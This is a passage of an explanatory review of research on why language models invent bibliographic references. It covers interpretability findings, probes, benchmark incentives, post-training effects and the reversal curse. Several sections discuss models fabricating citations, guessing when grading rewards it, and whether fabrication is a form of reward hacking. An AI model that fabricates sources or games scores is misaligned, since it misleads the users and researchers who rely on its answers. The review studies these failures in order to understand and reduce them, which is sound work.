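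Agrawal and colleagues infer that hallucination may be partly a problem of how models generate text, because the same model can detect many of the references it invents. Their inference is reasonable when the goal is to decide which titles to discard, but this doesn't help the model find real titles to replace them.

### How a model recognizes a name

A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched these activations for signs that a model recognized a name. They used the versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights, and asked them for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the names in between.

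The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which describe the activations x at a token as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each a is its strength (usually zero), and b is a constant. They compared how often each direction was active on known and unknown names, and chose the directions that best separated the two in all four categories. One of these directions was active on "12 Angry Men" and another on the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men".

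Their results suggest the following sequence when someone asks, for example, when LeBron James was born:

1. Early layers combine the parts of the name at its last token.
2. By the middle layers, a known-entity or unknown-entity direction is active at that token.
3. In later layers, attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy facts about the person to the place where the answer will begin. They draw less on the name if the unknown-entity direction is active.
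4. The assistant version of the model answers or declines.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the directions affect behavior by adding them to the assistant version's activations. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the smaller Gemma decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even a question about a well-known player. Removing that direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The added vector was about twice as large as the activations, so the direction may normally have a weaker effect than it did when added.

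The directions came from the base model but changed refusals in the assistant, so post-training seems to have connected an existing recognition signal to declining. The connection is imperfect, since the model leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names when Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew them.

### The paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a false reference inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They approximated parts of the model with 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognizable concept, and mapped which features activate or suppress which others. They checked the map by changing the features' strength in the original model.

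The researchers first gave Haiku the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, and it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no record of him. Declining is the default in conversation because the format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the group, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

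Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. It declined when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors.

| Name in the question | "Known" features | "Can't answer" features | Haiku's answer |
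|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Active | Suppressed | Correct sport |
| Josh Batson | Inactive | Active | Declines |
| Andrej Karpathy | Weakly active | Suppressed | A paper by other people |

In the Karpathy case, the conversation format promotes a refusal as usual. But his name activates several of the "known" features that Jordan's name activates, though less strongly, and these suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. Once Haiku starts to answer, it has to produce a title, and a famous deep learning paper is a likely one for a deep learning researcher.

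Two experiments support this account. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed the "known" features in the Karpathy prompt, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined to answer. When they activated the "known" features in the Batson prompt, Haiku invented an answer.

The model fails here because its "known" features respond to a person, while the user is asking about that person's papers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says such errors occur when Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. That description doesn't quite fit the Karpathy example, because Lindsey and colleagues attribute the guess to Haiku's knowledge of Karpathy's field.

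They also did not test whether Haiku had stored a correct title. Karpathy co-authored another well-known paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015). Haiku may have learned a real link between his name and "ImageNet" and continued with the more famous title, much as GPT-4.1 merged two papers by Goodfellow. In that case, Haiku had stored at least part of the right answer.

This is good evidence about one prompt, but we can't tell how many false references arise this way. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successful cases. They also had to change the features' activity by much more than its normal level, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan.

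The same mechanism could explain why models readily list papers on a topic. A request for papers on RFM analysis contains a familiar topic and no unfamiliar name, so it may suppress the default refusal before the model writes the first surname. Nobody has traced how a model processes such a request.

### Which kinds of fact invite a guess

Models guess more readily about some kinds of fact than others. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, about invented people, companies, landmarks and other subjects. They used 15 kinds of question, with 200 subjects for each. Since the subjects were made up, any specific answer counted as a hallucination.

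They compared the hallucination rates with how "linear" each relation is. A relation is linear if a single formula turns the model's representation of any subject, s, into roughly its representation of the right answer, o:

ô = Ws + b

For landmarks and their countries, the same W and b would have to work for every landmark. Lu and colleagues fitted the formula on some real examples and tested it on others. Their score is the average of cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o), which measures how much closer in direction the formula's output is to the right answer than the subject is.

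Models guessed more often when the relation was more linear, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. The relation between a landmark and its country scored 0.94, while that between a company and its chief executive scored 0.62. Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear formula gives a plausible output for any input, so an invented place such as "Tedoso Hall" still leads to "United States". But countries are also easier to guess than executives because there are fewer of them. The researchers' controls suggest that linearity matters beyond this, though they can't fully separate the two explanations.

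Authorship was not among the 15 relations. The closest were a company's chief executive and a person's father or mother, which also have personal names as answers. If authorship follows the same pattern, a model should be less likely to guess an author than a venue or year, which have fewer likely values. A request for a full reference may override this tendency because it requires every field.

The results may still help explain what the guesses look like. When the models answered wrongly about real subjects, their answers for linear relations were more often real things of the right kind, such as Nike as the maker of a camera accessory. For less linear relations, they more often invented a name, such as "Salomon Menuhin" for the violinist Yehudi Menuhin's father. The false RFM reference similarly combines a real journal with unexplained co-authors.

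### Right answers that the model does not give

A model may also have stored the right answer and still write a different one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for such cases in eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using 500 trivia questions. At the final layer, the right token wins if its margin is positive:

margin = score of the right token − score of its strongest rival

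For each failure, researchers tried to decode the first token of the right answer from the model's middle layers. They counted the failure as readable if that token scored higher there than up to eight wrong answers to the same kind of question. Depending on the model and the decoding method, 23 to 43 percent of failures were readable. Picking at random from nine candidates would succeed 11 percent of the time, and a control decoder trained on random labels reached 10 to 15 percent. Only 10 to 16 percent of failures were readable by all three decoding methods, so the number of readable failures depends heavily on the method.

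Ruscio and Thompson then raised the right token's support at the final layer to the level typical of correct answers, which put the right first token on top in 83 to 92 percent of failures. The researchers had to supply that token, so the result is not evidence that the models had stored the answers. The edit also worked at least as well on failures where nothing had been readable. Even with the right first token, the models completed the answer correctly in only 31 to 38 percent of the failures. A correct first token would probably help even less with a list of several authors.

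Better evidence comes from pairs of prompts that ask the same question in different formats, where the model answered only one correctly. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 such pairs per model. They copied activations from the successful run into the failing one, three quarters of the way through the layers. This recovered the first token of the answer in 56 to 89 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 12 percent when the activations came from a different question. In these cases the model had stored the fact, and the format determined whether the model produced it. The pairs are too few and too selectively chosen to show how common this is, and none of the questions asked for a full reference.

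### Training probes to detect false references

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Chen and colleagues trained one on Qwen2.5-32B's activations for each field of a reference, to predict whether that field was wrong. On topics outside the training set, the probes reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92 for their own field. When the probes were applied to a different field, their AUCs fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, close to guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately. Probes for Mistral-Small-24B transferred noticeably better between fields, so this separation varies from model to model.

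Chen and colleagues fed each finished reference back into the model and read the activations at the field's own tokens, so the probes don't show that the model detected an error before making it. The author probe's AUC was at least 0.89 at every layer, peaking at 0.935 at layer 46 of 64, and the year probe did best at layer 2. A model has done little processing by layer 2, so these probes may rely partly on surface clues, such as a very common surname or a year that the model often gives wrongly.

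Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared a general truth probe with one trained on citations, using Tülu 3 8B, an open assistant model. The truth probe, trained on 4,026 true and false statements, separated other such statements with an AUC of 0.947. On the model's own citations, its AUC was 0.434, no better than that of probes trained on shuffled labels. The citation probe, trained on real and fabricated citations, reached 0.886 on citations from other questions.

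Naboulsi also checked whether the citation probe was only detecting hard questions. Naboulsi measured difficulty by how often a related base model gave any citation in four attempts at a question. A probe trained to predict this measure scored only 0.522 at separating real from fabricated citations, so difficulty in this sense does not explain the result. But the measure describes only the question, so the citation probe might still be detecting how familiar the cited work is if most of the real citations were to famous papers.

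A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to separate right from wrong references, given labeled examples. It doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers, and Naboulsi rejects the conclusion that the model "knows" a citation is fake. A probe that detects a false author list also doesn't show that the model stores the true authors. Such a probe could still be useful as a warning, although these results suggest that developers would have to train it on references, and perhaps on each field separately.

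### Suppressing the neurons linked to errors

Changing the activations is a better test of whether they cause errors. Chen and colleagues measured how much each of Qwen2.5-32B's 1.77 million neurons (the small computing units in its layers) contributed to its layer's output while the model processed a field. They selected the neurons whose contributions most consistently predicted an error in that field. Then they had the model write new references with these neurons switched off or amplified fourfold, and as a control they switched off the same number of random neurons. Each row of the table gives the share of correct values in the field whose neurons they changed:

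| Field | Neurons selected | No change | Switched off | Random neurons off | Amplified fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 129 | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Switching off the selected neurons raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for titles and 6.2 for authors. It barely changed accuracy for DOIs, and lowered it by 2.0 points for years and 6.1 for venues. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so each gain is about six references. That is roughly one standard error if the references are independent, and could easily be due to chance.

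Amplification had much larger effects, but they look partly like general damage. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4 percent, and Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons for comparison. Amplifying the DOI neurons raised author accuracy to 23.7 percent, as did switching off the author neurons. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that particular neurons cause errors in particular fields. Switching off the author neurons also left more than three quarters of the author lists wrong, and it can't supply names that the model never learned.

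## Why models give a reference instead of saying they do not know

A model that has not memorized a paper's authors could decline to name any. OpenAI's researchers argue that models guess instead because guessing is the better strategy on the tests developers use to compare them.

### How grading favors a guess

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average if it answers and none if it declines. OpenAI's researchers point out that declining is therefore never the best choice, however small p is.

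Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines to answer those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, on average it scores 64 and gives 36 false answers, and a leaderboard will rank it above the version that declines.

A penalty for errors changes this. If an error costs k points, the average score for answering is

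p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, a test should therefore deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error:

| Penalty for an error | Answering pays above | Average score at 30% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
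| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

OpenAI's text gives a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 1, the guessing model in the example scores 28 and the cautious one still scores 60.

The researchers looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains errors. The researchers want developers to penalize wrong answers in the main benchmarks and state the penalties in the instructions. They think adding more tests designed only to measure hallucination would not be enough, because a model that declines to answer would still lose points on all the other benchmarks.

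The same incentive applies to each field of a reference. If a test counts correct fields and treats a blank as an error, a model gets a better expected score by always filling in the page numbers, even when it has almost no chance of getting them right.

This argument identifies the best strategy for a test-taker, but it doesn't show that training makes models adopt it, because the researchers did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them. Developers also train for goals other than test scores. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default when a user asks about an unfamiliar person. The incentive is real, but we can't use this argument to estimate how many false references it causes.

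### What post-training changes

Naboulsi, whose probe could separate real from fabricated citations, also measured how fabrication changes with post-training and with the wording of a request. The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but obscure works (with 2 to 49 citations), and a third concerned works that do not exist. Naboulsi publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

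The main analysis covers three families of open models: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Both Tülu 3 families are built on Llama 3.1. Each family has a base model and three later versions, saved after training on example answers, after training on preferences, and at the end of post-training. Every version answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricating if it had at least one fabricated citation, and as honest if it had no citations.

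On the obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8 percent for base models to 56.7 percent for finished models. Most of the rise came in the first stage of post-training, and the last stage added almost nothing.

Base models, however, rarely cite anything. Naboulsi's counts for all questions and prompts together allow a rough comparison among only those answers that contain a citation:

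| Family | Version | Answers with any citation | Answers with a fabricated citation | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | Base | 5.3% | 3.3% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 13B | Finished | 76.3% | 48.9% | 64% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Base | 21.3% | 9.4% | 44% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Finished | 80.3% | 52.8% | 66% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Base | 18.7% | 9.0% | 48% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Finished | 84.2% | 40.7% | 48% |

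In two of the three model families, answers with citations were about as likely to include a fabricated one before post-training as after it. The post-trained models also put more citations in each answer, so they had more chances to get one wrong. Post-training seems mainly to have made these models cite more often, without clearly making each citation less reliable.

#### The prediction that failed

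Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on questions about obscure works. A lack of knowledge alone should affect questions about obscure and nonexistent works similarly, since a model is unlikely to remember either. But if training had taught models to fabricate where doing so is rewarded, Naboulsi expected the largest increase where a real source exists but the model can't recall it.

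Fabrication rose on all three kinds of question, and it did not rise significantly more for obscure works. This result alone was weak evidence, because the study had only a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had planned for. Naboulsi then added three more models, which raised the chance to 83 percent. The difference was again not significant, and this time the rise was slightly smaller for obscure works. Post-training therefore probably produces a general tendency to supply citations, rather than one specific to hard questions.

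### What a request for citations changes

One of the four prompts was the question alone, and another added a request for at least two academic citations. With the request, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34.2 to 73.7 percent in post-trained models and fell from 9.0 to 0.8 percent in base models. The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points, the study's clearest result.

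The base models mostly stopped citing when the prompt asked them to cite, so the fall is not a sign of caution. Nor did every base model's rate fall. The rate for the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, one of the three added models, rose from 47.8 to 71.7 percent, and Naboulsi does not know why. With all fifteen models, the difference was 41.5 points, and the rise in post-trained models was almost the same as before.

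Asking for citations might also make answers longer, which leaves room for more references. To test this, Naboulsi used a third prompt that asked for at least three detailed paragraphs and did not mention sources. Post-trained models fabricated references in 45.5 percent of these answers, about 28 percentage points lower than when the prompt asked for citations. Length can therefore explain only a small part of the rise.

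The fourth prompt told the model to say so if it was not certain that a source existed, and that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. These are the rates for the original twelve models together, a quarter of them base models:

| Question about | Question alone | Citations requested | Long answer requested | Uncertainty allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known work | 16.2% | 44.9% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
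| An obscure work | 29.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
| A work that does not exist | 55.0% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 13.9% |

The request for citations had its largest effect on questions about well-known works, where recall should be best. One likely reason is that it required at least two citations. A model that could recall the work might still have to invent a second source, and one false citation made the whole answer count as fabricating. In the fifteen-model analysis, much of the effect disappeared when Naboulsi compared answers with the same number of citations.

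Naboulsi's prompt allowed models to say they were uncertain. This reduced fabrication for every kind of question, most of all for questions about works that do not exist. It also reduced the share of answers with any citation from 68 to 32 percent. Niimi's instruction to leave uncertain fields blank reduced fabrication much less in GPT-4.1, perhaps because that prompt also asked for five papers. Naboulsi's prompt did not ask for a set number, so a model could decline to give a citation and still follow the rest of the request.

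The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, because all of these rates depend on an imperfect judge. The judge, a language model with web search, checked the citations that databases could not confirm. In a sample of 150 citations that Naboulsi labeled by hand, it caught 78 percent of the fabricated ones, and 78 percent of the citations it judged fabricated really were. The original plan was to count every database match as real, but 8 of 20 matches in the sample were fabricated, so Naboulsi had the judge recheck 6,852 of them. Without that correction, the 47.8-point difference shrinks to 33.5 points.

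### A reward for sources, or obedience

Naboulsi set out to test whether fabricated citations are a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track. A person or program rating answers in post-training may prefer answers with sources without checking whether the sources exist. Training would then favor a model that always supplies sources.

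To see whether such a preference is plausible, Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations: their number, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked. In pairs of answers from the base and finished versions of OLMo 2, it scored the finished version's answer higher 85.8 percent of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 51.6 percent, close to chance. The scores therefore depended on how many citations an answer had, and hardly at all on how convincing they looked.

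This experiment shows that scoring answers by counting their sources would favor models that fabricate more. But it included no human raters and no reward model from a developer's real training, so it can't show that this is how the tested models learned to cite.

The other possible explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions. A model that follows instructions but can't check whether a paper exists will produce two citations when a user asks for two, even if no rater ever rewarded a false one. The long-answer prompt does not rule this out, because a model that follows requests for citations should cite more under one prompt than under the other.

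Naboulsi compares finished models and never changes the reward during training, so the design can't separate the two interpretations. A direct test would train the same base model twice, once with a reward for including citations and once with a reward only for citations that exist.

The timing of the rise gives some support to the second reading. Most of the increase had already appeared by the end of the first stage of post-training, which teaches a model to imitate example answers and involves no reward. The failed prediction also counts against a strategy of inventing sources on the questions where a false source is most useful. Still, developers choose the example answers and may favor ones that look well sourced, so a model could learn a preference for sources before any reward is used.

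### Prompts that forbid or demand references

Naser concludes that false references come from prompts and not from an intrinsic tendency of models. In the test behind this conclusion, ten models explained research topics without being asked for references, and software found no references in their 3,030 answers. The parser was stricter in this test than elsewhere. It counted a passage as a reference only if it had at least two of the following: an author and year, a journal or conference name, and a DOI or volume and page numbers. A mention such as "Smith (2020)" would not count.

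A bigger problem is that the prompt included two instructions not to cite papers, authors or references. The result shows that the models followed these instructions, but not what they would do if the user didn't mention references. Naboulsi's question-only prompt is closer to that situation, and two thirds of the answers to it contained citations. But those questions were about particular works, which may have made citations more likely even without a request for them.

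Stricter citation requirements seem to make the problem worse. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic documents. Those written under stricter requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Those written without citation requirements more often contained unsupported claims, so dropping the requirements may only change the kind of error. The sample is small for a comparison of four systems under several prompts.

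A larger test shows which demands models can meet. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, gave four models 144 research questions and asked for a paragraph with references, without search. The basic prompt asked for five references. Others limited the publication years, usually to a recent period of about five years, or asked for a survey of the field with eight references. The combined prompt included both demands and told the model not to claim access to its training documents. The table gives the share of references that software could match to real works:

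| Model | Basic prompt | Limited years | Survey | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

The software left many of the unmatched references undecided. When the researchers checked 35 of these by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and the other 15 remained unclear.

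The models did badly on recent work, which they remember poorly, but they kept listing it. When asked for references from a limited period, all four still gave five on average, and at most 2.6 percent of the references had a date outside that period. The models met the demands for number, format and date, which they could do without knowing any real papers.

Asking for more references did not always lower accuracy. Claude Sonnet was more accurate when asked for eight than for five, perhaps because a broad survey let it name more of the famous papers it remembered. The survey prompt also changed the task, so Zhao, Tang and Qian can't isolate the effect of the number of references.

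### How often current models guess

Some models decline to answer far more often than others. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 factual questions in six domains. A language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources, and they cover facts in general, not references in particular. Like OpenAI's researchers, Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests with no penalty for errors encourage guessing.

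What the firm calls the hallucination rate is

wrong answers / all questions the model did not answer correctly

where the second number includes the questions it declined. The rate is therefore not the share of all answers that are false. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and declines 15 has a rate of 50 percent. One that gets 20 right, gets 24 wrong and declines 56 has a rate of 30 percent, although it gives more false answers.

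Among models released in late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88 percent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 48 percent.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without answering many questions correctly. On a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1 percent. The most accurate model there, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67 percent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 43. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answered 24 percent wrongly and declined to answer about 9 percent. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, would then be about 73 percent.

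The rate can also change a lot without a similar change in knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had cut it from 92 to 51 percent at maximum effort, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of that fall must have come from declining more often, so developers can reduce guessing without first teaching a model more facts. It is less certain that models would also decline more often when asked for references, because a request for five complete references asks for dozens of fields, while a factual question asks for one answer.

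## The difference between storing a fact and being able to retrieve it

Training a model to decline more often reduces false references but doesn't add correct ones. To cite an obscure paper correctly from memory, the model has to learn the paper's bibliographic record, and it can store that record without being able to retrieve it.

Suppose a training text contains this sentence about an invented paper: The authors of "Roof Temperature and Nest Choice in Urban Swifts" are Petra Lindqvist and Omar Haddad. After training, a model might pass some of these tests and fail others:

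| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Completing the training sentence | The authors of "Roof Temperature and Nest Choice in Urban Swifts" are … |
| Answering a reworded question | Who wrote "Roof Temperature and Nest Choice in Urban Swifts"? |
| Answering in the reverse direction | What is the title of Lindqvist and Haddad's paper on swifts? |
| Using the fact in reasoning | Does the first author's surname come before "Moreau" in the alphabet? |

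The reverse question needs careful wording because Lindqvist may have written thirty papers, and "What did Lindqvist write?" would then have many right answers. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) counts a reversed question as valid only if the original fact supports its answer.

### Biographies that a model could recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li ran the best-known experiment on this difference between storing and retrieving facts in 2023. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, in that order. The person's name appeared only in the first sentence.

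They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on all the biographies, then finetuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half. Its training had included those people's biographies but no questions about them.

The model could recite the biographies almost perfectly, but it answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates (33 percent), which always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million weights, trained on every biography 1,350 times, also failed. It had more than 100 times the capacity needed to store the biographies, according to Allen-Zhu and Li's later capacity estimate.

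Varying the biographies made a large difference, even though the model and its training settings stayed the same:

| Training text about each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words, fixed order | 41% |
| One biography, its sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |
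| One biography, with questions about half of the people mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each detail from the model's activations at different points in a biography. When each person had only one fixed biography, a probe could hardly predict the employer until the word just before it. The model had learned that "Meta Platforms" follows a certain birth date, city, university and major, but it had not linked the employer to the name. When the biographies were varied and shuffled, the probes could predict every detail almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text.

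Reference lists resemble the unvaried biographies. If the swift paper appears in a model's training data only in near-identical references, the model may have learned which page numbers follow that whole string of text, yet be unable to give them when a user supplies only the title. Nobody in this line of research has tested references, but the experiment suggests that a hundred identical citations could teach a model less than a few differently worded descriptions.

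Mixing in questions from the start, four for every biography, helped in a different way. The model first learned about the people covered by the questions from the questions themselves, and only later became able to answer questions about the others. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who studies past exam papers.

Varied biographies of some people also helped the model answer questions about others who had only one. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data and finetuned the model on questions about them. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. A model might therefore learn to retrieve the records of obscure papers partly from the varied coverage of famous ones. But these models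 were trained on the same biographies hundreds of times, so the result doesn't show that a model could recall a paper that appeared only once in its training data.

### The reversal curse

A model that can answer a reworded question may still fail when the question reverses the order of the name and description it was trained on. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts about creators and their works, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They used 30 facts with the description first and 30 with the name first, along with 30 paraphrases of each that kept the order.

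GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time when the description came first in both training and the question, but 0 percent of the time when training had put the name first. In the second case, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and neither did models that had also been trained on other facts in both orders.

GPT-4 shows a similar asymmetry with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time. When given the parents it had named, it could name the celebrity child only 33 percent of the time, even with ten attempts at each. Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative because they could not check the order in which GPT-4's training text gave the names.

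#### Why next-token training produces it

Let t be the title of the swift paper and a its authors. The training sentence gives the title first, so learning it raises P(a | t), the probability of the authors given the title. The reverse question needs P(t | a). Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(t | a) = P(a | t) P(t) / Σ P(a | t′) P(t′)

The sum runs over every possible title t′. In principle, a model that knows the forward probabilities has enough information to answer the reverse question, but nothing in next-token training makes it do this calculation. Berglund and colleagues suggest that each training step changes how the model represents the title, so that the title leads to the authors. The step doesn't need to change how the model represents the authors, because it scores only the prediction of their names.

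In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that when a very simple one-layer model is trained in one direction only, it gives the right answer to a reverse question exactly the same score as every wrong answer of the same type.

Most citation styles put the authors before the title, while a paper's own first page usually puts the title first. A model trained on the swift paper mainly through reference lists has therefore learned mainly to predict the title from the authors, but users often have a title and want the authors. Zhong and colleagues also tested models in the title-to-author direction, giving each one a title and year. Reversal could explain some of the wrong author lists they found, but they did not test for it.

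#### When models avoid it

Models can easily reverse a fact if it is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash all of Berglund's dataset as context, and it chose the right name from four options almost every time. After finetuning on the same data, it was right almost 0 percent of the time, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Finetuning had failed to teach it the reverse link and had also taught it to favor names it had practiced producing, whatever the question.

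The most direct remedy is to train on both directions. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rewordings and reversals of each training sentence, and finetuning on the result did about as well as putting the data in the prompt. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, automated this by training on every text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order but names intact. They argue that even training on the whole internet would not remove the problem, because so many facts are rare.

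Changing what the model has to predict during training also works. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learned by filling in blanks, scored about 80 percent on a reversal task where Llama scored 0. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) investigated why by training models to restore hidden parts of each sentence. On Berglund's celebrity data, reversal accuracy reached 86.4 percent for a BERT model and 45.0 percent for Gemma 3 4B. When the researchers never hid the name that answers the reverse question, accuracy fell to 0 for both.

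Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' activations for a fact and its reverse, and found them about as different as those for two separate facts. This suggests that the models stored each direction separately. The tests could detect only linear connections, so a nonlinear one may exist.

Ma and colleagues found a partial substitute for reversed data. They finetuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on invented marriages, adding sentences equivalent to "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Neither sentence names both spouses. The model then answered about half of the reverse questions, compared with almost none before. This is compatible with Coda-Forno's result, because the added sentences do train the model to produce "Alice". But the success rate fell from nearly 100 percent for names of one token to about 50 percent for two and 10 percent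 for three, and a paper's title usually has many more tokens.

A model can also learn to reverse a fact from related facts. Lampinen's finetuned model did better than chance on reverse questions, without any reversed examples, when a larger invented dataset included many statements about the same categories and properties. A model might learn to reverse the link between Lindqvist and the swift paper in the same way if the training text also described Lindqvist's research on birds.

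### Using a fact in reasoning

In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether models could use facts learned from the biographies. One model could give everyone's birth month with 100 percent accuracy. Yet after 25,000 practice questions, it could not determine whether the birth month of a person not covered by those questions was even or odd unless it wrote down the month first. Models also failed to compare two people's details without first writing them down, even after 2.5 million examples.

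By analogy, a model asked whether the swift paper's first author comes before "Moreau" in the alphabet should write "Lindqvist" before it answers. Models that write out their reasoning can do this without being told. Writing the fact out first did not help with reverse search. No training method let the biography models find a person from a birth date and other details unless the training text had given those details before the name.

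### Stored but unretrieved facts in current models

The experiments so far used small models or invented facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They distinguish two levels of learning:

- A model *encodes* a fact if it can supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. There were two such tasks, and passing either was enough.
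- A model *knows* a fact if it can answer all four of a set of questions, two direct and two reversed, without the passage.

A model passes if more than half of its gradable answers from eight attempts are correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without writing out their reasoning.

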